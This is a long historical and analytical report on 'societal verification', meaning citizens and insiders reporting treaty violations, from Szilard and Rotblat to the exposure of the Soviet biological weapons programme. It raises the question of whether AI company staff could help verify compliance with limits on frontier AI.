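# Societal verification: citizens and scientists who report treaty violations, and what their record implies for AI staff

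## What is societal verification?

Societal verification is the idea that the people who live or work under a treaty should help to police it. States ordinarily use official inspectors, satellites and other instruments to check one another's compliance. Under societal verification, the community at large, or groups within it such as scientists and engineers, would also tell an outside authority if their own side broke the agreement. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) traces the idea to a 1946 essay by the physicist Leo Szilard. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, revived it in 1992 and gave it its present name.

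### How states check a treaty

Verifying a treaty means collecting and weighing information to judge whether its members are complying. Collecting the information is called monitoring and is technical work. *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), a report by an expert group at the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the judgement as political. Monitoring data are rarely conclusive, so somebody has to decide what the treaty requires, how much doubt to tolerate and how serious a given breach would be.

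*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, sets this standard for a verification system: a reasonable chance of finding a militarily significant violation while there is still time to act. Nobody expects the system to catch everything, but it can still deter, because a government that thinks of cheating cannot know whether anyone will notice. Deterrence also grows with the number of separate sources, because fragments of information from several may together reveal what no single source does. This is the basic case for including people. A government can hide a building from satellites and leave a site off the list it gives to inspectors, but it cannot run a weapons programme without telling at least some of the staff what the work is for.

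Verification usually starts with a declaration, in which a state lists its relevant sites, materials and equipment. Inspectors then visit to check whether the list is true. Routine visits follow a schedule and imply no suspicion. A challenge inspection takes place at short notice at a site where another member suspects a violation. States treat challenge inspections as a last resort, and UNIDIR and VERTIC noted in 2003 that states had seldom used them. The weakness of declarations is that inspectors mostly visit the sites the state has listed. Iraq did undeclared nuclear work for years, most of it outside the normal scope of inspection, and the discovery was still recent when Rotblat took up the subject.

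Technical intelligence is information from satellites, aircraft, sensors, intercepted communications and environmental samples. Diplomats call a state's own equipment for collecting it "national technical means", and some treaties forbid other members to interfere with this equipment. A few also require members to make their weapons easier to see from space. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991) obliged the United States and the Soviet Union each to open the roofs of its missile silos on request so that the other could count the missiles by satellite. Satellites are poorly suited to checking dual-use work, which can serve either permitted or forbidden purposes, because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines may look just like one that grows them for weapons.

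Some writers on disarmament in the late 1950s and early 1960s used the term "non-physical inspection" for finding out what people know about violations. As Bansak (2012) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, physical inspection involves looking for facilities, chemicals or seismic tremors, while non-physical inspection involves looking for people who know of a violation. An engineer on a secret project may be able to tell inspectors what a building is for, who ordered it and when the work began. The engineer may also be mistaken, lying or familiar with only part of the project, so inspectors would still have to check the account against other evidence.

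### The treaties

Four agreements matter most for the history of the idea, and they differ widely in who checks compliance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Members without such weapons agree to use their nuclear facilities and materials only for peaceful purposes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to confirm that they do. The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) bans the development, production, stockpiling, use and transfer of chemical weapons. It has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and each member must make violations by individuals a crime under national law.

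The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) bans producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counts 190 member states after two more joined in 2025. The convention has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. CBW Events, which publishes reports from the convention's meetings, wrote in 2026 that the convention still lacked formal verification arrangements but that biological weapons had not become as widespread as many commentators had feared. Under a treaty like this, evidence of cheating has to come mainly from intelligence services or from people who took part.

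The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), concluded in 2017, goes further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty by banning nuclear weapons for every member. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* traces it to a group of states without nuclear weapons that wanted to draw attention to the humanitarian consequences of nuclear war, and dates its entry into force to 22 January 2021. *Majority of the world now signed on to TPNW*, from the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, counts 74 member states after Ghana ratified in 2025. The members still have to arrange much of the verification. The treaty text, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires them to designate an international authority to verify that a nuclear-weapons programme has been permanently eliminated. During the negotiations, three Princeton researchers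 proposed a "Rotblat clause" that would have written societal verification into the treaty, but the states did not agree to it. The members will next review the treaty at its first review conference, which the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025) lists for 30 November to 4 December 2026 in New York.

### Citizens and insiders

In *Societal Verification*, Rotblat (1993) defined the term as monitoring "by means other than technological verification" that involves the whole community or broad groups of it. Technological verification, by contrast, needs small teams of specialists.

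Societal verification has two forms. In citizen reporting, any member of the public tells an international authority about a violation by their own state. Rotblat wanted national law to make this both a right and a duty. The other form is whistleblowing by people with expert knowledge, above all the scientists and technologists whom any serious violation would need. Rotblat used "whistle-blowing" rather loosely, to cover both people inside a forbidden project and organisations of scientists that would keep registers of their colleagues and notice when one of them changed jobs or stopped publishing. A scientist who notices such a change is doing something useful, but has no first-hand knowledge of the project.

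Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian make a more useful distinction, based on how far a person takes part in the state's programme. People in the relevant facilities and industries can observe recruitment, purchases and the nature of the scientific work, while people who live near a site or along a transport route see construction, convoys or damage to the local environment. An insider is therefore a person who knows of a violation through their work in the programme or organisation that commits it. The difference affects the quality of the evidence, since a neighbour can report that lorries arrive at night but an insider may know what is in them. Insiders probably also face more risk, because an employer that discovers a leak has few people to suspect.

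### Whistleblowers, defectors and spies

Insiders who pass on secrets are usually named according to whom they tell and why. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing to an authority, an outside body or the public, usually hoping that somebody will stop it. A defector leaves for another state and tells its government what they know. Defectors have various motives, including fear and ambition, and they may offer the information in exchange for refuge. A recruited spy usually stays in the job and secretly gives a foreign intelligence service the information it asks for, whether for money, from conviction or under pressure. That information may have nothing to do with wrongdoing, as with the design of a legal missile.

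These words describe acts, and one person may fit more than one. A whistleblower may have to flee abroad, and a defector may later publish a book. Governments have often ignored the distinction, and Rotblat complained that they denounced people who followed their conscience as "dissidents, traitors or spies". His own examples blur it too. Andrei Sakharov was a physicist who publicly criticised the Soviet government and was later sent into internal exile. Mordechai Vanunu was a technician who told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons work and later served a long prison sentence. The United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for conspiring to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. Only Vanunu was a whistleblower in the sense above, and even he exposed a covert programme rather than a breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Israel had not joined. The Rosenberg case was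 about espionage, and grouping it with the other two makes it easier to argue that reporting a violation is just spying.

The distinction matters to treaty design. Some arms control treaties permit national technical means only "in accordance with international law", a phrase that UNIDIR and VERTIC explain is meant to exclude espionage. The line is less clear in practice, because "national technical means" is also a euphemism for everything a state's intelligence services collect, and negotiators have tended to avoid defining it. Still, a treaty can name an authority to which citizens or employees may report, whereas it can hardly invite its members to recruit spies in one another's laboratories.

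Who receives the information also matters. A defector or a spy informs one government, which may withhold the information to protect its sources and methods. If the government does share it with an international inspectorate, the inspectorate risks its impartiality by relying on intelligence from one or two states. A whistleblower who goes straight to the inspectorate avoids both problems. This works only if there is a body that can receive the report and act on it, and some treaties, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, have no inspectorate.

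### The turn to open data

Interest in reporting by citizens and insiders faded later in the 1960s. Bansak links this to the intensifying Cold War and the arrival of reconnaissance satellites, which let governments look for violations themselves. When Rotblat revived the idea after the Cold War, it still relied mainly on people, but by the 2010s its supporters were thinking about the devices people carry. Rose Gottemoeller, then the acting US under secretary of state for arms control and international security, suggested in 2012 that sensors in mobile phones would let citizens help detect possible treaty violations. Bansak imagined whole populations monitoring a nuclear test ban with an app that turned their phones into seismic detectors. He still included formal systems for citizen reporting and whistleblowing among the options. Gottemoeller warned that the newer options faced technical,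 legal and political barriers.

NTI's expert group went further in 2014 and left whistleblowers out of its definition. It describes states or international organisations using information that individuals and expert communities generate, without relying on "the tasking of citizens to become whistleblowers or amateur spies". The report opens with an invented case about a new facility, in which nobody who works there takes part. A blogger posts a commercial satellite image of the facility, specialists from several fields discuss what it might be, and officials combine the results with classified material, local media and social media posts.

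The group had two objections to the older idea. The first, which is fair, was that it ignored the vast amount of data the public now produces. The second was that it relied almost entirely on whistleblowing and so failed to reflect that governments make the final judgement about compliance. This objection is less convincing, because governments can weigh an insider's report as evidence, just as they would a photograph.

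Outsiders had been doing this kind of work for decades by 2023, when Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian brought scholars, officials and a satellite company together for a workshop at Princeton University. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, began publishing detailed reference books on nuclear arsenals in the 1980s. Commercial satellite pictures came on the market in the 1990s, and unfounded American and British claims about Iraqi weapons in the early 2000s gave independent analysts another reason to investigate for themselves. Al-Sayed (2022) writes in *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control* that this activity created the impression that more transparency would almost surely make the world safe from nuclear danger. The workshop report expresses more doubt and mentions the opposite view, that transparency can itself drive proliferation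 and arms races.

Its main criticism is that the analysts, most of whom work in the United States and Western Europe, put much of their effort into countries that leaders there already regard as a concern. Rotblat had wanted citizens to watch their own governments. Analysts who study a rival state's buildings in satellite images may do valuable work, but they do not replace an insider who knows what the buildings are for. From here on, this report therefore focuses on insiders and discusses the work of outsiders mainly to assess what the world could have learned without insiders.

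Insiders are also why societal verification is relevant to artificial intelligence. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, might agree among themselves to limit what they build or to run certain tests before release. States might also agree to impose such limits on them. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but not which model is being trained there or whether anyone skipped a test. The developer's own engineers would probably be among the first to know of a breach. If developers or states agree to limits, can their own staff help verify compliance?

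## Who proposed that citizens report their own governments, and how was it meant to work?

The first people to propose citizen reporting wanted governments to give up whole classes of weapons, and they doubted that inspectors could find everything a government hid. Between 1946 and 1961, a few scientists, engineers and lawyers in the United States worked out most of the parts of such a system: a duty to report violations, an international office to receive the reports, and protection, money and a way out of the country for those who reported. In the early 1990s, Rotblat revived the duty, the legal protection and the international office for a treaty that would abolish only nuclear weapons.

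### The first plans

Szilard's essay "Can We Avert an Arms Race by an Inspection System?" was a chapter of *One World or None*, a short book in which Compton, Bohr and colleagues (1946) explained the atomic bomb to the public. He proposed paying informants fifteen years later, after others had worked out much of the detail.

Lewis Bohn wrote about citizen reporting in a 1956 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. Rotblat credits Bohn and Seymour Melman with introducing the idea, and quotes Bohn's central demand that every government joining an arms control agreement make it a domestic crime to violate the agreement or "to keep secret from the agency for international control" any information about a violation. Each government would also have to publicise the law, and failure to do so would count as a major violation. The publicity rule is clever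 because foreign governments can check compliance with it far more easily than they can detect secret missile production. Anyone with a radio can hear whether a state is telling its citizens to report violations. The criminal law looks weaker, since a government that has ordered a violation is unlikely to prosecute the engineers who kept quiet about it.

RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) recommended this kind of non-physical inspection as a supplement to physical inspection. It appealed because it would work for almost anything a treaty might limit, whereas an instrument that detects nuclear explosions can't help find germ weapons.

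The fullest early plan came from Melman, who taught industrial engineering at Columbia University. Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, reported on a study of whether inspectors could police a ban on producing any major military equipment. He concluded that inspection could make evasion extremely difficult but could never guarantee perfect compliance. The study's technical papers described several gaps. Aircraft could not spot well-concealed missiles already in position, and a government could disguise military spending in its budget. Engineers could build some guidance systems from parts sold in well-equipped radio shops. No one knew how to check a state's declaration of the weapons it had already made.

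Melman proposed "inspection by the people" to address these gaps. Engineers can often find a substitute for a fuel or a component that inspectors are watching, but no secret programme can do without people. Melman estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any of the world's larger land areas. One intercontinental missile took about 400,000 hours of labour, or 200 person-years, so the whole force would take between 40,000 and 80,000 person-years. The work also needed almost every kind of skilled industrial, technical and scientific worker, and a single defector would expose the secret. Inspectors therefore needed to succeed at only a few of the many points where the evaders had to avoid detection.

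His plan explicitly required citizens to report violations. The international inspectorate would have guaranteed radio and television time and newspaper space to explain the treaty and describe signs of a violation, such as parts machined to unusual precision, college workshops that made military components and certain kinds of accident. Citizens would reply by post. To check that nobody was intercepting their letters, the inspectorate would constantly mail itself test letters from all over the country, using inks, papers and adhesives chosen to reveal tampering. Anyone who reported secret arms production would automatically come under the inspectorate's protection, which might mean temporary security at home or help moving abroad.

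Melman also supplied some of the best arguments against his own plan. In many American industries people did not know what their products were for, sometimes because managers deliberately withheld the information. Far fewer people may therefore be able to report a weapon than work on it. The armed forces of large countries also had many of the skills needed to make weapons in secret, and their members were under military discipline. Germany between the wars and Jewish organisations in Palestine had both made arms in secret, and could draw on the strong convictions of much of the population. Melman replied that public support for reporting, of the kind that a 1958 opinion poll found in six countries, could have frustrated both efforts. He assumed that Germans and Palestinian Jews of the time would have answered such a poll in the same way, which is doubtful.

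The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn turned the idea into treaty language. Their 1958 book, *World Peace Through World Law*, proposed a revised United Nations Charter with a UN Inspection Service to supervise disarmament. In the article that Rotblat reproduces from the 1960 edition, anyone with information about a violation "shall immediately report" it to the service. The General Assembly would make rules for rewarding informants and for giving them and their families asylum. No nation could penalise an informant, whether a person or an organisation, "directly, or indirectly". The word "indirectly" matters because a government that may not imprison an engineer can still stop the engineer from ever working again. But a ban on reprisals is of little use unless somebody outside the country notices them, a problem Szilard took up in 1961.

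### Szilard's million dollars

Szilard set out his scheme in a satirical story, *The Voice of the Dolphins* (reissued by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2019). In the story, American, Russian and Chinese scientists meet in Vienna in 1987 to discuss general disarmament, at the invitation of highly intelligent dolphins. The Americans say that no number of foreign inspectors could reassure them as long as Russian scientists and engineers were helping their government hide bombs. One of the Russians then suggests giving those scientists and engineers a reason to come forward.

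The head of the Soviet government would repeatedly tell the country that the government wanted to keep the treaty in force and that any violation must be the work of "overzealous subordinates". Reporting a violation would be a patriotic duty, and the government would pay the informant a million dollars. An International Control Commission would keep offices in every Russian city, where an informant could go with the whole family and make a statement. If the commission judged that the statement revealed a violation, the government would have to deposit the money at once and would get it back only if it could prove the information wrong.

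Szilard's rules would let informants leave the country with their families. Those who stayed would report to the commission every six months to show that they were alive and free, and would collect an instalment of the award each time. Arresting or shooting an informant would itself violate the treaty, and anyone who reported it would also earn a million dollars. Clark and Sohn had simply forbidden reprisals, whereas under Szilard's rules a missed appointment would alert the commission to one, though an informant could be in prison for up to six months before that happened.

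Rotblat called the book "quixotic", but Szilard was serious about the proposal. He had discussed it with Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, on 5 October 1960 and with others in Moscow that December. In *On Disarmament*, a paper for the Pugwash conference of scientists, Szilard (1961) wrote that he was now convinced the Soviet government would seriously consider it. He admitted that he had no final answer on whether that government, even if willing, could create conditions in which its citizens would really report.

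The paper also explains why a government might want informants. Szilard thought that no treaty could list every possible evasion. But the United States, the Soviet Union and China could each leave a disarmament treaty whenever they liked, so a state that valued the treaty would have to convince the other two that it was not cheating. Each could choose how to do so. On this view, a government would use informants to reassure its rivals and keep a useful treaty in force.

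In the American version, the president would make the broadcast, the money would come from the President's Contingency Fund, and the informant would pay no income tax on it. Szilard saw two drawbacks. If nobody had hidden any bombs, people would tire of looking. And Soviet citizens who heard the same speech from their own leaders might not believe that any agency would act against the government's orders. The second drawback weakens the scheme in his story, which depends on Russians believing that an agency would.

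He therefore suggested a game for the United States. The government would appoint committees of three to seven people to hide real bombs and rockets, and would pay each member a bonus of a year's salary for every year their weapon stayed hidden. The committees could lie, cheat and threaten. They could also tell "gullible citizens" that other countries were cheating and that America had to keep a few bombs back. Each committee would describe its hiding place in a sealed, numbered envelope, and the government would deposit these envelopes with the commission, along with others containing blank paper. Citizens who found a weapon would win a substantial reward. The government would then identify the matching envelope, and if it could not produce one, the weapon was illegal.

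Other countries could measure how well this worked by opening a sample of the envelopes. Suppose the government deposits 200, half of them blank, and after two years citizens have found 80 of the 100 hidden bombs. Of the 120 envelopes that remain, 20 describe bombs that are still hidden. A foreign government that opened 50 at random would expect to find about eight descriptions, and could work out that citizens had found roughly four in five of the bombs. Szilard argued that if weapons in the game rarely stayed hidden for more than a year or two, no agency would risk hiding one outside the game.

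This follows only if a government could not hide a real bomb better than a bomb in the game. Szilard asserted that it could not, but a government that wanted to cheat could choose its most loyal people and threaten them with far worse than losing a bonus. The game does have a less obvious merit, which is that a citizen who found a bomb would not know whether it was part of the game, and so could report it without feeling that they were accusing their country. People would also learn to distrust the excuse that secrecy was necessary because others were cheating.

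Szilard saw that informants work best when a state has no military secrets left. In the story, the Russians warn that they could never let informants reveal the positions of missiles the treaty allowed them to keep. The conference therefore decides to send international inspectors along with every legal missile, so that any missile without inspectors must be illegal. Informants could then reveal anything except the location of mobile missiles. Governments could "inspect" informants as they passed on their information to make sure they kept to this, so an informant would be speaking to the commission while watched by the government he or she was accusing.

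Some of the Americans in the story expect informants to expose any serious violation, but worry that their own government might not respond by leaving the treaty. The conference therefore proposes intermediate responses, including a partial return to higher levels of arms and a fund to compensate countries that lose money by imposing sanctions. None of the other early plans deals so directly with what should happen after a report turns out to be true.

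### Why interest faded

Some work on the subject continued. Bohn's *Whose Nuclear Test* (1963) applied the approach to a ban on nuclear tests, and Rotblat notes that a law journal published a reassessment of "inspection by the people" in 1971. But the main proposals had all grown out of plans for general and complete disarmament, which were prominent on the United Nations agenda in the early 1960s. Once it became clear that governments would not disarm on that scale, the reason for citizen reporting disappeared too. Rotblat adds that the United Nations, which had a central role in most of the plans, was losing stature at the same time.

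Bansak's explanation, the arrival of reconnaissance satellites, accounts for where governments turned for information. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* adds that American fears of spying had already worked against citizen reporting, and that states developed high-altitude aircraft, air-sampling planes and satellites in secret and kept control of them. With this equipment, a government could watch its rivals without inviting its own citizens to talk to foreigners. An undated paper in the declassified files of the NRO, the US agency that runs spy satellites, warns that the more satellites succeeded, the less interest and money other sources of intelligence would attract. The paper concerns intelligence in general, but the same neglect would have affected informants.

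### Rotblat's plan for a world without nuclear weapons

Rotblat later tied citizen reporting to a narrower aim than general disarmament, the elimination of nuclear weapons. He argued that technology could already verify a treaty that cut nuclear arsenals to a few per cent of their size at the time, but not one that abolished them. For other weapons, verification that is 90 to 95 per cent effective is generally acceptable. Nuclear weapons are so destructive that, for every state to accept a treaty eliminating them, the error in verification must be "very nearly zero". Fifty hidden warheads would make little difference between two states allowed to keep a thousand each, but if no other state had any, their owner could blackmail the world.

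Rotblat did not define his percentages, but treating them as chances of detection shows what a second system would add. If technology has a 95 per cent chance of exposing a violation, one violation in twenty escapes. If citizens would independently expose 80 per cent of those that escape, the total rises to 99 per cent. To reach 99.9 per cent, they would have to expose 98 per cent of them, which is a lot to expect. The calculation also probably overstates the benefit, because the two chances are unlikely to be independent. A government that takes great care to hide a plant from satellites will probably be just as careful about whom it employs there.

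Melman and Szilard would not have accepted such a strict standard. Melman thought ending the arms race would improve security enough to justify the risk of someone cheating successfully. Szilard expected that a state could hide a few bombs, but not a delivery system that could endanger a great power. A bomb could still be carried on an ordinary airliner, so he proposed putting inspectors on every plane that could cross an ocean. If they were right, a disarmament treaty could do without near-certainty, and citizen reporting would be a useful extra rather than a condition of the treaty, as it was for Rotblat.

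Rotblat's plan would also have more trouble exposing old bombs than new ones. He believed that keeping a secret arsenal, like building one, would involve many specialists and complex facilities. That is plausible for production, which Melman's arithmetic covers, but Szilard assumed in his game that a handful of people could hide a finished bomb. A state that had just given up thousands of warheads might need very little help to hide a few, and Rotblat feared those most.

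The plan starts with a treaty clause that would require each member to make reporting violations a right and a duty under its national law. Giving an outside body sensitive information about national security would then be a legal obligation instead of treason. Rotblat was surprised that nobody had done this before, and wanted negotiators to put a similar clause into every future treaty to test whether states would accept it. The states that negotiated the 2017 nuclear ban treaty did not include one.

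Rotblat set two conditions for success. Governments would first have to see the abolition of nuclear weapons as a realistic aim, and an international authority would have to be strong and independent enough to enforce the treaty. He had in mind an agency under the United Nations, which he hoped the end of the Cold War had restored to its proper role. Television and newspaper advertisements would remind people of their duty to report and tell them whom to contact. Rotblat was wary of Szilard's rewards. He would have paid informants' expenses, but he thought that people should report out of moral obligation and that larger sums might encourage false reports.

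Scientists' and engineers' organisations would keep registers of colleagues that would show job moves and gaps in publication. They would also look for other signs of a violation: a new university project without a proper justification, the recruitment of more young scientists than a project's stated purpose required, and unusually large orders for certain equipment and materials. The treaty would close or convert weapons laboratories such as Livermore in California and remove the legal basis for secret research. Physicists would then publish all their work, so colleagues would notice if one stopped.

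Rotblat thought that such monitoring need not look like spying on one's colleagues, but many of them would disagree. A hostile government could also do real harm with a list of scientists whose careers somebody is watching. The signs don't prove much on their own, since people also stop publishing when they fall ill, have children or join a company with trade secrets. At most, inspectors could use the registers to decide where to ask questions.

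The table compares the plans. For Bohn and for Clark and Sohn it follows Rotblat's account, and a dash means that no provision appears.

| | Bohn | Melman | Clark and Sohn | Szilard | Rotblat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | National law makes it a crime to keep a violation secret | Explicit obligation of citizens under the treaty | Anyone with information must report it immediately | Patriotic duty, announced by the head of government | Right and duty in national law, required by a treaty clause |
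| Immunity | – | Automatic protection by the inspectorate | No nation may penalise informants, directly or indirectly | Arresting or shooting an informant violates the treaty; check-ins every six months | Reporting becomes lawful under the treaty and national law |
| Reward | Financial and other rewards | – | Under rules made by the UN General Assembly | One million dollars from the informant's own government | Expenses; larger sums doubtful |
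| Asylum | – | Help in moving abroad | For informants and their families | Freedom to leave with family and money | – |
| Receiving body | International control agency | International inspectorate | UN Inspection Service | International Control Commission | Agency under the United Nations |
| Penalty for false reports | – | – | – | Award returns to the government if it disproves the report | Possible penalties for deliberate falsehood |

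Rotblat's plan has the strongest legal basis, but in some respects it does the least for the person who reports. Rotblat relied on law and conscience, while Szilard had relied on money, the chance to leave the country, and regular proof that the informant was still alive. The difference matters where a government ignores its own laws.

### Sovereignty and loyalty

A treaty that dictates national laws and tells citizens to take state secrets to a body outside the country is open to the complaint that it infringes sovereignty. Rotblat replied that every treaty gives up some sovereignty. As a precedent he cited the British House of Commons, which had conceded that European Community law took precedence over its own. Britain later left, so such concessions can be withdrawn. He also argued that the wholly sovereign state was out of date and incompatible with world security, but few governments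 would sign a treaty for that reason. He had a better, more modest argument that the reporting law would only back up a promise the government had already made on its citizens' behalf, so a government that meant to keep the promise would lose little. Szilard's approach avoids much of the dispute, because each great power would choose its own means of reassurance and could leave the treaty at any time.

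Governments have good reason to worry that informants will reveal secrets unrelated to the violation. An engineer who exposes an illegal warhead may also reveal how the country's lawful defences work. Rotblat's treaty would have left conventional forces and their secrets in place, so it would have needed some version of Szilard's rules about what informants may disclose.

Rotblat considered the stigma of informing one of the hardest parts of the problem. Children do not tell on their brothers and sisters, and workers who expose a fellow union member may be shunned. Groups need loyalty to survive, but their worst members exploit it because the victims keep quiet. Rotblat thought that legal approval would remove the stigma of reporting, and he also wanted to teach people "loyalty to mankind". People are already loyal to a family, a town, a profession and a nation. He argued that as groups grew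 larger and offered their members more security, loyalty to the larger group came to take precedence. Nuclear weapons threaten everyone, so he thought the next step was loyalty to humanity as a whole. He expected scientists to take it first because their work already crosses borders.

The weak point in this argument is that nations won people's loyalty partly by protecting them, and no world body yet offers comparable protection. Someone who reports a violation out of loyalty to mankind still has to live among fellow citizens who may regard the report as betrayal. Szilard's scheme required a smaller change in people's loyalties. His informant is a patriot who helps the government keep its word when officials disobey it. This appeals to a loyalty that people already have, but it works only where they believe that the government means what it says. If the country's leaders ordered the cheating,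 the informant would need something like Rotblat's wider loyalty.

### Dictatorships

Nobody expected citizens to report as freely in a dictatorship as in a democracy. Melman thought a government that ruled by terror could force people to keep a programme secret even if they resented it. He wrote that unless the Soviet system changed, inspection there would have to rely almost entirely on the inspectors. But he allowed that the inspectors' presence and repeated invitations to cooperate might slowly make people more willing to speak.

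Rotblat used Iraq under Saddam Hussein as a test case. He imagined that nearly every state had joined the treaty and adopted the duty to report. If Iraq refused to join, other states would treat the refusal as a declaration that it wanted nuclear weapons and would respond with economic sanctions and strict import controls. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory, where Iraqis could bring information. A few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. He added that even non-democratic countries would have many scientists with a social conscience, especially once reporting had become a legal duty.

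The argument is persuasive about states that refuse to join, though import controls have nothing to do with citizen reporting. It is much less persuasive about Iraq as a member, because Saddam could have signed the treaty, passed the required law and punished anyone who used it. A monitoring office makes it easier to deliver a report, but secret police can watch who goes in. Rotblat also proposed to disregard all anonymous reports to protect against hoaxes, which would exclude the people with the best reasons to hide their names. He did not say how an informant's family would get out of the country, although Clark and Sohn, Melman and Szilard had all made some provision for escape.

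Rotblat was right that a few reports are enough to open an investigation. But he had justified the whole system by the need for near-certainty, and he claimed only that reporting in dictatorships would greatly reduce the chance of an undetected violation. He conceded that inspectors there would need to be much more vigilant. So by his own standard, citizen reporting would help least in the countries where other states most feared a violation.

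### Who watches whom

Outside analysts can use satellite images to study a dictatorship without asking its citizens to take a risk, but they focus heavily on states already under suspicion. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* describes a cycle that produces this focus. A government's policy towards an adversary, or sometimes a specific tip, leads analysts to buy images of a site there. They publish their findings in the news media, politicians discuss them and call for an investigation, and the investigation raises new questions that start the cycle again. Each round confirms the belief that the country is hiding something. The workshop report borrows the term "selective gaze" for this. The market for satellite images reinforces the pattern, because governments are often the largest buyers and sellers vet their customers.

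Al-Sayed argues that states have co-opted some of the most prominent work of this kind to serve American and Western interests, and that it does little to reduce nuclear danger. This criticism bears more on trust than on whether the findings are true. A secret enrichment plant is a violation even if an American tip led to its discovery, but a government that sees foreign analysts examine only its own sites and those of its allies has little reason to accept their work as part of a neutral system. The workshop report suggests that monitoring may even breed mistrust if citizens do not use it to hold their own governments to account.

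Rotblat's plan avoids this bias in principle, because every member state would place the same duty on its citizens, but in practice it would probably have produced the opposite bias. People in open societies could have reported most safely, and their newspapers would have repeated what they said, so democracies' violations would have been exposed sooner than their rivals'. Cautious officials in Washington or London would therefore have had a reason to oppose citizen reporting even if they did not intend to cheat.

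## How was the Soviet biological weapons programme exposed?

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded the kind of programme it banned. Western governments suspected this for years but did not confront Moscow at the highest level until after a senior scientist defected in October 1989. Few cases test Rotblat's idea so well, because the violation was very large, it depended on the kinds of scientists and technicians he had in mind, and satellites could do little to reveal it.

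The fullest history is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. According to CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, they drew on interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, papers from the Communist Party's Central Committee, and declassified American and British documents.

### A ban without inspectors

The United States announced in November 1969 that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a treaty to ban the weapons everywhere. Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that the Soviet Union opposed the proposal until 1971 and then negotiated the final wording with the United States. The British draft had covered research and provided for verification. In slides about the book for the University of Maryland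 (2013), Leitenberg notes that the two superpowers removed both. When the Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975, it stated that it had no biological weapons, and nobody had the right to inspect its facilities to check.

The Soviet programme dated from 1928. In 1971 several leading scientists wrote to the Central Committee that molecular genetics could produce better weapons than the old methods of selection had. Leitenberg thinks they mainly wanted money for their field. These scientists helped to start the programme's work in molecular genetics, although Rotblat expected scientists to be the first to put humanity ahead of their country, and some surely would.

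The weapons programme carried out new research, development and production under the cover of Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation whose creation the British weapons inspector David Kelly (2002), in *The Trilateral Agreement*, dates to 1973. The Irish Times' 2001 obituary of the first defector, *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, mentions several thousand scientists and technicians. Christopher Davis, who served on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff and debriefed the defector, gave a much higher figure in a Frontline interview, *Dr. Christopher Davis*: about 50 establishments and tens of thousands of people over 25 years, not counting the Defence Ministry's own institutes. Some of the establishments did legitimate work, and others built equipment for the rest, so the two figures may not count the same people.

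### What the staff knew

Biopreparat gave different employees different explanations of their work. Leitenberg's University of Maryland slides describe three levels. The "open legend" was that an institute did civilian work, which was true of about 15 per cent of what it did. Some employees were told a "closed legend", that the institute was developing defences against biological attack. Only a third group was officially told that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, a large institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff held the clearance for this level.

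Melman had warned in 1958 that far fewer people might be able to report a weapon than worked on it, and Vector is an extreme example. But Igor Domaradski, who headed Biopreparat's research council, remarked that only a baby could have failed to understand what the work was for. If he was right, many more people at Vector than the 30 with clearance had a fair idea of the truth, but they had no papers to prove it. Taking evidence out would have been hard for anyone, because each institute had two KGB departments that controlled its security, records and communications. The difference between how many people had clearance and how many worked out the truth also matters when estimating how likely such a project is to leak.

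Many employees may also not have known that the work was illegal. Biopreparat's scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about the convention. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the convention had come into force but did not print Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing stocks. Under Bohn's publicity rule, this omission would have been a detectable violation, since any foreign diplomat who read Russian could see what *Pravda* had left out.

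Scientists at the Defence Ministry's institutes did know about the convention. Their superiors told them that the United States was breaking it too and that their job was to defend the motherland. Szilard had hoped that his game with hidden bombs would teach people to distrust this excuse. Leitenberg adds that American agencies fed Soviet intelligence false information about biological weapons from about 1965 until 1971. After 1969, this included the claim that the United States was secretly keeping its offensive programme. He calls the operation "inconceivably stupid", but he found no trace of it in the available Politburo papers and no Soviet informant had heard of it, so it may not have influenced anybody.

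### Sverdlovsk

In 1979 anthrax killed people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The journalist David Hoffman points out in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) that a military biological facility stood just upwind of the affected neighbourhood. Soviet officials insisted that the outbreak had natural causes, such as tainted meat. Hoffman obtained internal Soviet documents about the outbreak from the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official.

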